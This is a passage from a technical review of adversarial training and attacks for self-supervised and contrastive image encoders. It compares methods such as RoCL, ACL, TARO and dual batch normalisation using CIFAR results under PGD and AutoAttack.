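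Fan and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the tasks. The margin condition from the previous section helps to explain how this could happen. Adversarial pretraining on rotations only has to stop an attack from moving the features across the boundaries between the four angles. Cats and dogs both usually have their heads above their feet, so a network can learn to predict the rotation of either reliably without learning a stable way to tell them apart. The linear classifier then has to separate them along directions in which an attack can still move the features a long way. Supervised adversarial training avoids this problem when the classes stay the same, because it trains the network to keep those classes apart under attack.

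The partial finetuning results fit this account. With rotation pretraining, finetuning on adversarial instead of clean images raised robust accuracy from 18.22% to 45.10%, so the frozen blocks must have passed on plenty of usable information. But the later layers needed labelled adversarial images to learn which of that information was stable, and they can also learn some robustness of their own.

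### Regularisation, extra signal or better starting weights

There are several possible reasons why a self-supervised task helps even when labels are available. It might act as a regulariser that stops the network from fitting its training images too closely. It might supply a training signal that the labels lack, such as the attention to shape that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. Self-supervised pretraining might also give adversarial training a better starting point.

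Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, analyzed the components of the method using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested it with 20-step PGD at the training budget of 8/255 and at a slightly larger one.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 85.46% | 44.69% | 34.60% |
| With rotation loss on clean images | 86.59% | 44.51% | 33.89% |
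| With rotation loss on attacked images, attack raises classification loss only | 86.24% | 45.77% | 35.54% |
| With rotation loss on attacked images, attack raises both losses | 84.61% | 48.11% | 38.76% |
| With jigsaw loss on attacked images, attack raises both losses | 83.90% | 47.57% | 37.66% |

Learning to predict rotations of clean images improved clean accuracy but not robust accuracy at 8/255. Most of the robust gain appeared only when the training attack also targeted the rotation head. Kucer and colleagues explain this as a form of ensemble training, in which the network learns to withstand attacks on more than one objective. The rotation task needs its own copy of the images. When Kucer and colleagues trained both heads only on randomly rotated images, robust accuracy fell to 36.60%. A jigsaw task works nearly as well as rotation.

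This contradicts an ablation by Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that the rotation loss helped about as much when the attack left it out. They used all four rotations of every image, while Kucer and colleagues used one at random and a different network. Neither team's results show which difference matters.

The evidence that pretraining provides better starting weights is mixed. In the same experiments, adversarial rotation pretraining raised the robust accuracy of later supervised adversarial training from 44.01% to 45.91% when the pretraining attack used the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the overall length of the perturbation. With the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack, robust accuracy fell slightly, to 43.70%. Once the rotation loss was part of the main training, neither kind of pretraining helped further. Chen and colleagues found a consistent gain from both adversarial and ordinary pretraining.

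The best-supported benefit of these tasks is regularisation. After a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones, which is called robust overfitting. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the version of the network that had the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, trained a ResNet-18 with many additions and attacked each version using AutoAttack. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy.

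| Added to adversarial training | Training images | Test images | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Self-supervision | 55.0% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Weight decay | 67.2% | 41.9% | 45.2% |
| AutoAugment (stronger image alterations) | 52.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Self-supervision adds 5.7 points without early stopping, almost exactly what Hendrycks and colleagues reported, but with early stopping the plain network is 2.2 points ahead. Stutz and colleagues used only 1,000 test images, so the 2.2-point gap could be chance, but a real advantage of five or six points for self-supervision would probably have shown up. Weight decay, which just keeps the weights small, follows much the same pattern. Only extra unlabelled images keep their advantage with early stopping.

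This casts some doubt on the ablations too. Kucer and colleagues chose which version of each network to keep by its clean accuracy, as did Chen and colleagues for their main results. Choosing this way doesn't guard against robust overfitting, so some of the gains they measured may be due to an overfitted baseline.

### What is left of the 2019–2020 gains

Part of the pretraining gain remains under AutoAttack. Fan and colleagues found 48.13% robust accuracy for the three-task encoder after AFF, compared with 46.19% for supervised adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.53% and 21.61%. These gains of about two points and one point are useful, but well below the five points that Chen and colleagues measured for the same pretraining.

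The gain shrank mostly because the baseline was better, not because the attack was stronger. Even under 20-step PGD, Fan and colleagues found a gain of only 1.6 points. Their pretrained network scored 51.52%, close to the original 52.22%, but their baseline scored 49.89% instead of 47.22%, despite being a smaller network. Training recipes have improved a lot since 2020, and the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier now reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack. A gain of a few points over a baseline from that year is weak evidence about whether a rotation or jigsaw task would still help such a model.

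### Contrastive terms in recent defences

Newer work has mostly replaced the puzzles with contrastive losses, and its testing varies widely in quality. Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use labels to pull images of the same class together and add a loss that enforces a margin between classes. They report better accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. This is weak evidence, because a network that resists that attack may still have no resistance to PGD.

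In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) train an encoder to give an image and two attacked copies of it similar features, with other images as negatives. They make one copy with PGD and the other with CW, another gradient-based attack. They then freeze the encoder and train a linear layer on CIFAR-10 labels. With a ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), they report 68.67% accuracy under PGD, 59.85% under CW and 55.28% under the fast gradient sign method.

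These results are suspicious. PGD takes many steps within the same budget, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much as a single-step attack, but here it reduces accuracy much less. An undefended ResNet-18 also kept 12.60% accuracy under this PGD attack, while the one Kim and colleagues attacked at 8/255 fell to 0.00%. Ghosh and colleagues' attack was probably too weak, and they did not use AutoAttack, so the 68.67% shouldn't be compared with the AutoAttack results above.

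A much better-tested method puts the contrastive term inside the attack. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, argue that a normal attack disturbs only some of the fragile features a classifier relies on, which leaves the network free to go on using the rest. Their attack on an image $x$ looks for the $x'$ that solves

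$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(C(x)\,\|\,C(x')\big)+\beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{con}}(z',z).$$

The first term measures how much the classifier's prediction $C$ changes. The second is a contrastive loss on the features $z'$ and $z$ of the attacked and original images. Its positives are all the images that the classifier currently puts in the same class as $x$, so raising the loss pushes the attacked image away from all of them.

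Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and 46,000 unlabelled ones, which received pseudo-labels (labels assigned by a model). Their method reached 52.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 42.94% for RST, an earlier method that also trains on pseudo-labels. Every method in the comparison used early stopping, so robust overfitting is a less likely explanation for the gain. On an average of clean and robust accuracy, the full method scored 59.4 and RST 49.2. The full method's score fell to 54.9 when it produced pseudo-labels the way RST does, so better pseudo-labels, rather than the contrastive term, account for a little under half of the difference.

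With only the 4,000 labelled images, the method reached 30.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.44% for TRADES and 29.68% for the best rival supervised defence. The contrastive attack therefore had almost no advantage over that rival without unlabelled images.

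## Attacking an encoder without labels

A supervised attack moves an image away from its correct class. Without class labels, the attacker has to maximise a quantity computed from the encoder's features instead. The attack can push an image's features away from those of another view of the same image, pull them towards those of a different image, or both. This choice matters for training as well as testing, because an encoder mostly learns to resist the kinds of perturbation it is trained on.

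### The instance-wise attack

RoCL does both. Kim and colleagues treat each training image as a class of its own, as SimCLR does, and perturb a view so that the encoder mistakes it for a different image. They call this an instance-wise attack. Let $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$ be two random views of an image $x$, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(a, P, N)$ be the contrastive loss of a view $a$ with positives $P$ and negatives $N$. Each step of the attack is

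$$t(x)^{i+1} = \Pi_{B(t(x),\varepsilon)}\Big(t(x)^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{t(x)^{i}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}(t(x)^{i}, \{t'(x)\}, N)\big)\Big).$$

The attack is PGD with the other view $t'(x)$ in place of the label. Kim and colleagues take seven steps of just under 2/255 each and limit the total perturbation to 8/255. Since the views are random, the same photograph gives a new adversarial example each time it comes up in training.

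Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and there is only one negative. Before the attack, the view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the negative, so the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9/0.5}}{e^{0.9/0.5}+e^{0.1/0.5}} = -\log\frac{6.05}{6.05+1.22} = 0.18.$$

If the attack changes the view's similarity to its partner to 0.3 and its similarity to the negative to 0.6, the loss rises to 1.04, and the view is now closer to the negative than to its partner. If the attack had only moved the view away from its partner, the loss would have risen to 0.51, so more than half of the increase comes from moving towards the negative.

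A real batch has hundreds of negatives, and each one pulls on the view with a strength proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/\tau)$. At a temperature of 0.5, a negative with similarity 0.6 pulls only 2.7 times as hard as one with similarity 0.1, so the attack moves the view towards many negatives at once more than towards any one of them. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of these negatives belong to the same class as the view. Moving a cat towards other cats uses up the perturbation budget without bringing the view closer to a class boundary. Qi and Shah describe a method that removes these false negatives from RoCL and ACL to make their encoders more robust.

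### RoCL's training loss

Once it has the attacked view $t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}$, RoCL trains the encoder to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x), \{t'(x),\, t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}\}, N\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}, \{t'(x)\}, N\big).$$

The first term matches the clean view with two positives, its clean partner and its own attacked copy. The loss sums their exponentials in the numerator, so the closer positive gets the stronger pull. If the clean partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the attacked copy 0.3, the copy gets just under a quarter of the pull. The second term is the same loss that the attack raised, and on its own it would give the usual min-max problem.

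The second term has a weight of $\lambda = 1/256$. In shorter training runs, raising this to 1/16 lowered robust accuracy from 38.05% to 35.12%. The choice of partner in this term mattered more, which is surprising given the term's small weight. Replacing $t'(x)$ with $t(x)$, the view from which the attack started, lowered robust accuracy from 36.71% to 29.97%.

Kim and colleagues describe RoCL as the first method to train a robust network without any labels. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) had already trained encoders so that the features of an image and those of its adversarial copy share as much information as possible.

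### Which loss to attack

Kim and colleagues also tried three simpler attacks, which only move the view away from its partner and don't use negatives. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD after SLF.

| Loss that the training attack raises | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| Squared error | 88.35% | 40.12% | 7.88% |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40% | 21.05% | 1.65% |
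| Cosine similarity (lowered) | 73.49% | 9.30% | 0.06% |

The first two are effectively tied at 8/255, since halving or doubling $\lambda$ alone changes robust accuracy by about a point. If the tie is real, the attack doesn't need negatives, and RoCL's robustness must come more from its training loss, which kept the negatives in all four versions. The squared-error attack would then be the better choice, because its clean accuracy is 4.6 points higher.

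The low result for cosine similarity is puzzling. If the vectors had length 1, attacks on squared error and on cosine similarity would be identical, because the squared distance would equal $2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}$, as in BYOL's loss, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The 31-point gap must come from the lengths of the vectors or some other difference in the set-up.

All these figures were measured with PGD, which is especially unreliable for RoCL. In *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) retrained RoCL and measured 42.89% robust accuracy under PGD but 27.19% under AutoAttack. For ACL, the figures were 39.37% and 35.97%, so RoCL leads by 3.5 points under PGD and trails by almost nine under AutoAttack. *ASTrA* (Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) lists another team's results for RoCL, with 28.40% under PGD and the 26.12%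 under AutoAttack given earlier. That PGD figure is 14 points below Kim and Ha's, but the AutoAttack figures differ by only one point. The choice of attack may therefore explain more of RoCL's fall from its original 40.27% than the small gap for ACL suggested. With errors of this size, a near tie under PGD could hide a large difference between the contrastive and squared-error attacks.

The same doubt applies to RoCL's results on unseen attacks, which use a different norm from the training attacks. Kim and colleagues compared RoCL with supervised adversarial training, using a ResNet-18 for both.

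| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Supervised adversarial | RoCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.63% | 83.71% |
| $\ell_2$, budget 0.25 | 72.26% | 66.39% |
| $\ell_2$, budget 0.5 | 59.26% | 63.82% |
| $\ell_1$, budget 7.84 | 66.74% | 79.21% |
| $\ell_1$, budget 12 | 55.74% | 76.17% |

RoCL is ahead in three of the four attacks, by 20 points in the last. Kim and colleagues conclude that keeping an image's identity stable is a more fundamental defence than protecting class boundaries. But when the $\ell_2$ budget doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the supervised network loses 13 points and RoCL loses less than three, although RoCL had already lost 17 at 0.25. A plateau like this can be a sign of gradient masking. RoCL may well have some advantage against unseen attacks, but these figures probably overstate it.

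### Moving towards a chosen image

BYOL and its simpler relative SimSiam, which has no slow-moving target network, train on positive pairs alone. An untargeted attack on such a method can only reduce the similarity between the two views in a pair. Moving one view's embedding in any direction away from the other's does this, but many of those directions don't bring it close to another class. Kim, Ha and colleagues argue that the resulting adversarial examples are too easy for the encoder to learn much from.

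They support this with a theorem that, in a linear model, an attack without negatives produces smaller perturbations than a contrastive one. This can't be right as stated, because the perturbation that moves a linear model's features furthest always uses the whole budget, so no other attack can produce a larger one. The proof compares the values that the two attack objectives reach, not the sizes of the perturbations. The argument about direction is more convincing and doesn't depend on the theorem.

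Their remedy is a targeted attack, which makes the perturbed view as similar as possible to some other image $x'$ in the batch. Their method, TARO, picks the image with the highest score

$$S(x,x') = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) + H(p'),$$

after rescaling the two parts to a comparable size. The first part favours images whose features are already close to those of $x$. In the second, $p'$ is the network's final output for $x'$, read as if it were a set of class scores, and $H$ is its entropy, which is high when no score stands out. The aim is to find an image that is similar to $x$ and hard to classify, since it probably lies near a class boundary. The score excludes the view's own partner, and choosing targets adds less than 5% to training time.

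For contrastive methods, TARO keeps the negatives and replaces only the positive-pair part of the attack. The table compares untargeted attacks with TARO on CIFAR-10 after SLF.

| Method | Clean, untargeted → TARO | PGD, untargeted → TARO | AutoAttack, untargeted → TARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 72.65% → 84.52% | 16.20% → 31.20% | 0.01% → 22.01% |
| SimSiam | 71.78% → 74.87% | 32.28% → 44.71% | 24.41% → 36.39% |
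| RoCL | 78.14% → 80.06% | 42.89% → 45.37% | 27.19% → 27.95% |
| ACL | 79.96% → 78.45% | 39.37% → 39.71% | 35.97% → 35.81% |

Targets help a great deal in methods without negatives but hardly at all in methods with them, as expected from the argument about direction. SimSiam with TARO scores slightly higher than ACL under AutoAttack. The gain for BYOL is less certain because the untargeted version is Kim, Ha and colleagues' own reimplementation of BYORL, an adversarial version of BYOL. The original BYORL publication reported 37.88% with a larger network.

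Most of the benefit comes from using a target, even a random one. With SimSiam, a random target raised accuracy under PGD from 32.28% to 42.85%, and TARO's selection rule added less than two points. Choosing by similarity alone gave 44.59%, almost the same as the full rule, while choosing by entropy alone gave 40.35%, worse than choosing at random. Kim, Ha and colleagues found that a third of the targets for aeroplanes were ships or birds, the two classes that a supervised robust network most often confuses with aeroplanes. Random choice among ten equally common classes would give about a fifth, so the rule finds confusable classes only somewhat more often than chance.

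*Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (2022) makes the attack closer to a class-level attack. Its method, SwARo, clusters the images and uses the clusters as pseudo-labels. It then pairs images at random and chooses the attack's goal based on whether they share a cluster. This could avoid using the perturbation budget to move one cat image towards another, but only to the extent that the clusters match the real classes.

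The more recent *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that untargeted attacks without negatives are not always weak. It trains a BYOL-style encoder with an attack that increases the squared distance between the normalised outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. The attack perturbs the original photograph instead of a cropped and recoloured view. The weight of the adversarial loss starts at zero and rises steadily during training, because the encoder collapsed when trained with the full weight from the start. The paper reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack 11.25 points above the 55.54% of the best supervised ResNet-18 in its comparison.

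If this result holds up, the views and the training schedule may be partly responsible for the trouble with untargeted attacks. But nearly 67% is very high for a ResNet-18 trained with a five-step attack, so an evaluation error is a real possibility. The best earlier self-supervised result that Fang and colleagues cite, 50.60%, comes from AFF, which suggests that their figure includes adversarial training with labels.

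### Whether an instance-level attack covers class-level attacks

For an encoder without adversarial training, a label-free attack can do as much damage as one designed for a specific task. Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 by lowering the cosine similarity between an image's features and those of its perturbed copy. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, so it produces one vector for each image patch and a summary vector called the class token. The perturbations were small, typically changing each pixel value by about 2.5/255. The table gives results on the PASCAL VOC photo dataset for the smallest DINOv2 model.

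| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Label-free, on the class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Label-free, on the patch vectors | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| On classification | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| On segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2% |

The label-free attack on the patch vectors is almost as effective as each specialised attack on its own task. Cosine similarity can therefore be an effective attack objective, even though it performed poorly in RoCL's ablation. But the attack's success still depends on which features it targets. Attacking the class token in the middle layers instead of the last layer left classification accuracy as high as 91.1%.

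Pulfer and colleagues found it important to subtract the average feature vector first. If all the vectors share a large common component, they point in similar directions, and the angle between two of them is a poor measure of how different the images are. Centring reduced a masked autoencoder's accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%, but changed it by less than half a percentage point for DINO and DINOv2.

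Label-free attacks can be weaker than attacks that use class labels, even on undefended encoders. Pulfer and colleagues found the label-free attack significantly weaker than task-specific ones across their tests of masked autoencoders and I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden image regions. The gap is much larger after label-free adversarial training, as in Kowalczuk and colleagues' tests of the robust DINO encoder. An attack moves an undefended encoder's features so far that they cross class boundaries in almost any direction. Adversarial training reduces that movement, so the attack has to aim at a boundary, which it can't locate without labels.

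RoCL pretrains its encoder without class-level attacks. The encoder still resists these attacks far better than one trained with ordinary SimCLR, but much less well than a network trained with supervised adversarial training.

Kim and colleagues also offer evidence that instance-level attacks are strong, though it may be confounded. Images from an instance-level attack on RoCL lowered the accuracy of a separate supervised robust network to 47.25%, while images from a class-level attack on RoCL left it at 69.83%. When they doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255, the instance-level figure barely changed, at 47.42%. A stronger attack should have lowered it further, so much of the drop may have come from something other than the perturbation, perhaps the cropping and recolouring of the views.

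### Newer objectives and adaptive strength

Recent attacks on pretrained encoders add terms to the objective. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* describes an attack that disturbs both a transformer's output features and its attention, which controls how it combines information from different patches. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) combines cosine similarity with a penalty on the squared change to the image, to keep the perturbation small overall.

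In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to generate a perturbation for each photograph that moves its features as close as possible to those of a chosen "threat image". TARO also aims at a chosen image during training, but this attack does so to control the classifier's answer. It succeeds if a classifier the attacker has never seen gives the perturbed photograph and the threat image the same class. Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and trained the generator on CIFAR-10 too. The average success rate was almost 100% for classifiers on CIFAR-10, 93% on STL-10 and 61% on a dataset of animal photographs.

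On the animal photographs, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against SimCLR but 34% against BYOL. The gap was largely due to the generator's training data, because training the generator on the animal photographs raised the rates to 100% and 99.9%. An attacker can therefore control an undefended encoder's classifier using only feature distance to a single image, whether or not the encoder was trained with negatives.

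An attack's strength can matter as much as its objective. In ASTrA, a second network sets the budget, step size and number of steps for each training image, and is rewarded when the attacked views have a high contrastive loss. The budgets range from 3/255 to 15/255, and the network settles mainly on 7/255, 11/255 and 13/255. On CIFAR-10, Chhipa and colleagues report 46.40% accuracy under AutoAttack after SLF, compared with 37.65% for ACL's fixed attack and 38.21% for random settings.

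ASTrA also adds a loss term that matches clean views with attacked ones, so not all of the gain can be credited to the attack. Chhipa and colleagues tested the two parts separately on ACL, which reached 49.27% after AFF with neither. The new loss alone raised this to 50.04%, the adaptive attack alone to 50.58%, and both together to 50.84%. Adding the adaptive attack to RoCL raised its AFF result from 47.88% to 49.10%.

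## Which pairs of images the training pulls together

The training loss can match an attacked view of an image with another attacked view, a clean view, or both. RoCL matches a clean view with both another clean view of the same image and its own attacked copy, so it is hard to tell which match produces the robustness. ACL is more informative because it tests the options separately.

### Three ways to pair clean and attacked views

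SimCLR matches two clean views, $v_1$ and $v_2$, of each image. Jiang and colleagues tested three ways to add attacked views:

- Adversarial to adversarial: PGD perturbs both views, and the encoder learns to match the two results.
- Adversarial to clean: PGD perturbs one view, and the encoder learns to match it with the other, clean view.
- Dual stream: the encoder learns to match the two clean views with each other and, separately, the two attacked views with each other.

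They chose the dual stream as the final version of ACL. Each training step first draws two random views of every image in the batch. Five steps of PGD then perturb both views together, to raise their contrastive loss $\ell$ as far as possible:

$$\delta_1,\delta_2 = \arg\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\|\delta_2\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell(v_1+\delta_1,\, v_2+\delta_2;\,\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

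Finally, the step adjusts the weights to lower the sum of the clean and attacked losses, with $\alpha = 1$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(v_1, v_2;\,\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{clean}}) + \alpha\,\ell(v_1+\delta_1,\, v_2+\delta_2;\,\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

Both streams share the weights $\theta$. Each also has a small set of normalisation parameters of its own, $\theta_{\mathrm{clean}}$ or $\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}$.

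Jiang and colleagues compared the designs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They used AFF with the TRADES loss and measured robust accuracy with PGD.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| Selfie, the patch-guessing task | 80.05% | 49.83% |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Adversarial to adversarial | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| Adversarial to clean | 80.82% | 52.11% |
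| Dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Matching attacked views only with each other barely improves robustness over SimCLR with no attack, and it lowers clean accuracy below that of a network without pretraining. Jiang and colleagues think this requirement is too strict and degrades the features. Replacing one of the attacked views with a clean one adds two points of robust accuracy. The dual stream adds another 0.7 points and gives the best clean accuracy. Most of the gain therefore requires clean views somewhere in the loss.

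The gain over random weights is 3.5 points. It rises to 5.3 points on CIFAR-100 but falls to 1.3 points with a much larger network on CIFAR-10. Selfie's gain is only half a point, compared with nearly four in its original experiments, probably because TRADES is a stronger baseline.

The dual-stream loss never compares an attacked view with a clean one, so only the shared weights connect the two streams. ASTrA adds a loss term to ACL that makes this comparison, which may explain its small gain.

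### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Batch normalisation is a standard layer that keeps the values inside a network in a steady range. For each feature $x$ it computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,\gamma + \beta.$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are statistics of the current batch, while the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. At test time, running averages from training replace the batch statistics.

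ACL passes clean and attacked views through separate normalisation layers, a design called dual batch normalisation. With a single shared set of layers, robust accuracy after AFF fell from 52.82% to 40.10% for the dual stream and from 52.11% to 35.60% for adversarial to clean. Both results are far worse than starting from random weights. However, finetuning lasted only 25 epochs, and a network with random weights needed about 75 to pass 47%, so a network with poor starting weights had little time to recover.

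The usual reason for separating the layers comes from Xie and Yuille's *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019). They proposed that clean and adversarial images belong to two domains with different feature statistics. A single $\mu$ and $\sigma$ computed from the mixture would then suit neither domain.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by separating only the statistics or only the scale and shift. They trained a ResNet-18 with labels on a mixture of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The table gives robust accuracy at two perturbation budgets.

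| Separate for clean and attacked images | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Statistics ($\mu$, $\sigma$) | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Scale and shift ($\gamma$, $\beta$) | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Both | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |

At 8/255, separating either the statistics or the scale and shift removes most of the problem. At 16/255, separating only the scale and shift works as well as separating everything, while separating only the statistics gives less than half the benefit. Zhang and colleagues also swapped the statistics, normalising attacked images with the clean images' statistics and vice versa. Robust accuracy at 16/255 hardly changed (22.40% against 22.51%), which is difficult to explain if each kind of image needs its own statistics.

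Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier evidence that clean and attacked images form two domains. Xie and Yuille had compared statistics from layers with different scales and shifts, which affect the statistics of later layers. With the same scale and shift, the statistics of clean and attacked images differed only slightly, and no more than those of clean images and images with random noise of the same size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network instead has two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, and that a separate scale and shift for each lets it do both.

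PGD alone would almost completely miss the damage that shared layers do in this experiment.

Zhang and colleagues did not test contrastive pretraining, but one of ACL's results fits their account. With the encoder frozen and its adversarial normalisation layers in use, a linear classifier trained on clean images reached 79.76% clean and 30.31% robust accuracy. With the clean normalisation layers and the same convolutional weights, it reached 91.02% clean and 0.20% robust accuracy. Jiang and colleagues took this as confirmation that clean and adversarial images have distinct statistics. But switching layers also changes the scale and shift, so the result supports the two-task account equally well. In effect, ACL trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder and a robust one that share nearly all their weights.

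### Attacked views that drift towards the negatives

An instance-wise attack moves a view towards the negatives, which creates a conflict in any loss that then uses the attacked view as a positive. Suppose the attack on an image $I$ produces a view $A$ whose features are close to those of a negative $N$. The loss pulls $I$ towards $A$ and pushes it away from $N$, even though $A$ and $N$ now have nearly the same features. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (Yu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) calls this identity confusion.

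The gradient shows what goes wrong. With a single negative and features of length 1, a step that lowers the loss moves the features of $I$ in the direction

$$(1-p)\,(z_A - z_N),$$

where $p$ is the share of the softmax that goes to the correct partner. If the attack succeeds completely, $z_A - z_N$ is close to zero and $I$ hardly moves, however high the loss. The same step still moves $A$ towards $I$, which is the useful half of the update.

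If $N$ is a false negative, the loss causes a second problem. When an attack moves the representation of a cat image towards those of other cats, the loss pushes the original image's representation away from them, although a classifier would need the representations of all cat images to be close together.

Yu and colleagues therefore let the two members of a pair move by different amounts. They replace the ordinary similarity between a clean view $z$ and an attacked view $z'$ with

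$$\mathrm{sim}_\alpha(z,z') = \alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(z,\mathrm{sg}[z']) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}(\mathrm{sg}[z],z').$$

The symbol sg means that the gradient treats the vector in brackets as a constant. The similarity keeps its usual value, but $\alpha$ controls how much of the movement falls on the clean view. The complete loss also gives weights to the positive and to each negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = -\log\frac{\lambda^{p}_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}_\alpha(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\lambda^{p}_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}_\alpha(z_i,z_j)/\tau)+\sum_k \lambda^{n}_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}_\alpha(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

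With $\alpha = 0.5$ and all weights equal to 1, this is InfoNCE. Yu and colleagues changed it to treat attacked views as both "inferior positives" and "hard negatives". For inferior positives, they set $\alpha$ below 0.5 so that clean views move less, then raise it towards 0.5 during training as attacked views come to lie closer to their originals. For hard negatives, they make $\lambda^{n}_{k}$ larger for more similar pairs, which pushes an attacked view hardest away from the images it resembles most. They then correct the weights by subtracting the estimated contribution of false negatives, using a guess at how common each class is.

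In a simple version of adversarial contrastive learning, very low values of $\alpha$ hurt performance, and the best values were small but above zero. At $\alpha = 1$, where only the clean views move, the encoder collapsed. This supports the claim that attacked views pull their partners towards other images. A fixed $\alpha$ raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% without changing robust accuracy, while the rising $\alpha$ raised robust accuracy under PGD from 50.27% to 51.37%.

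Yu and colleagues then added both changes to RoCL and to AdvCL, a method by Fan and colleagues that also trains on pseudo-labels. The table lists robust accuracy with the original loss, then with the asymmetric loss.

| Method and finetuning | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RoCL, ALF | 47.82% → 50.90% | 31.81% → 30.37% |
| CIFAR-10, RoCL, AFF | 50.54% → 52.95% | 46.69% → 47.05% |
| CIFAR-10, AdvCL, SLF | 51.00% → 52.65% | 43.48% → 42.92% |
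| CIFAR-10, AdvCL, AFF | 53.35% → 53.74% | 49.58% → 50.28% |
| CIFAR-100, RoCL, SLF | 18.49% → 22.54% | 7.58% → 8.58% |
| CIFAR-100, AdvCL, SLF | 27.99% → 29.12% | 19.57% → 21.43% |

Under PGD, robust accuracy improves in every row. Under AutoAttack, the gains on CIFAR-10 are less than one percentage point after AFF, and accuracy falls when the encoder stays frozen. More of the gain remains on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy improves more reliably, rising from 81.35% to 83.15% for AdvCL on CIFAR-10 after SLF.

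The evidence for correcting false negatives is mixed. When AdvCL also used the similarity weights, removing the correction lowered its robust accuracy under PGD by 1.35 points. But with the correction and no similarity weights, AdvCL had 76.93% clean and 50.01% robust accuracy, both lower than plain AdvCL's.

### False negatives and crowded class boundaries

False negatives may also help explain why ordinary contrastive encoders are fragile. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue that a contrastive loss pushes every image away from every other, including those of its own class, so the features spread evenly over a sphere. On their account, this leaves each class wide and many images close to a boundary, so an attack needs to move an image's features only slightly to change its class.

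They tested the argument on ResNet-50 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 without attacks. One used a supervised contrastive loss, in which all images of a class are positives for each other and only images of other classes are negatives. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class in that encoder, and 1.19 times in the self-supervised encoder. Under AutoAttack with a small budget of 1/255, the supervised contrastive encoder kept 24.3% accuracy, an ordinary supervised network 18.6% and the self-supervised encoder 13.7%.

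These results are consistent with the argument but do not isolate the effect of false negatives, because the supervised contrastive loss also adds positive pairs. On CIFAR-100, the supervised contrastive encoder was slightly less robust than the ordinary supervised network (11.9% against 13.6%) but more robust than the self-supervised encoder (8.7%).

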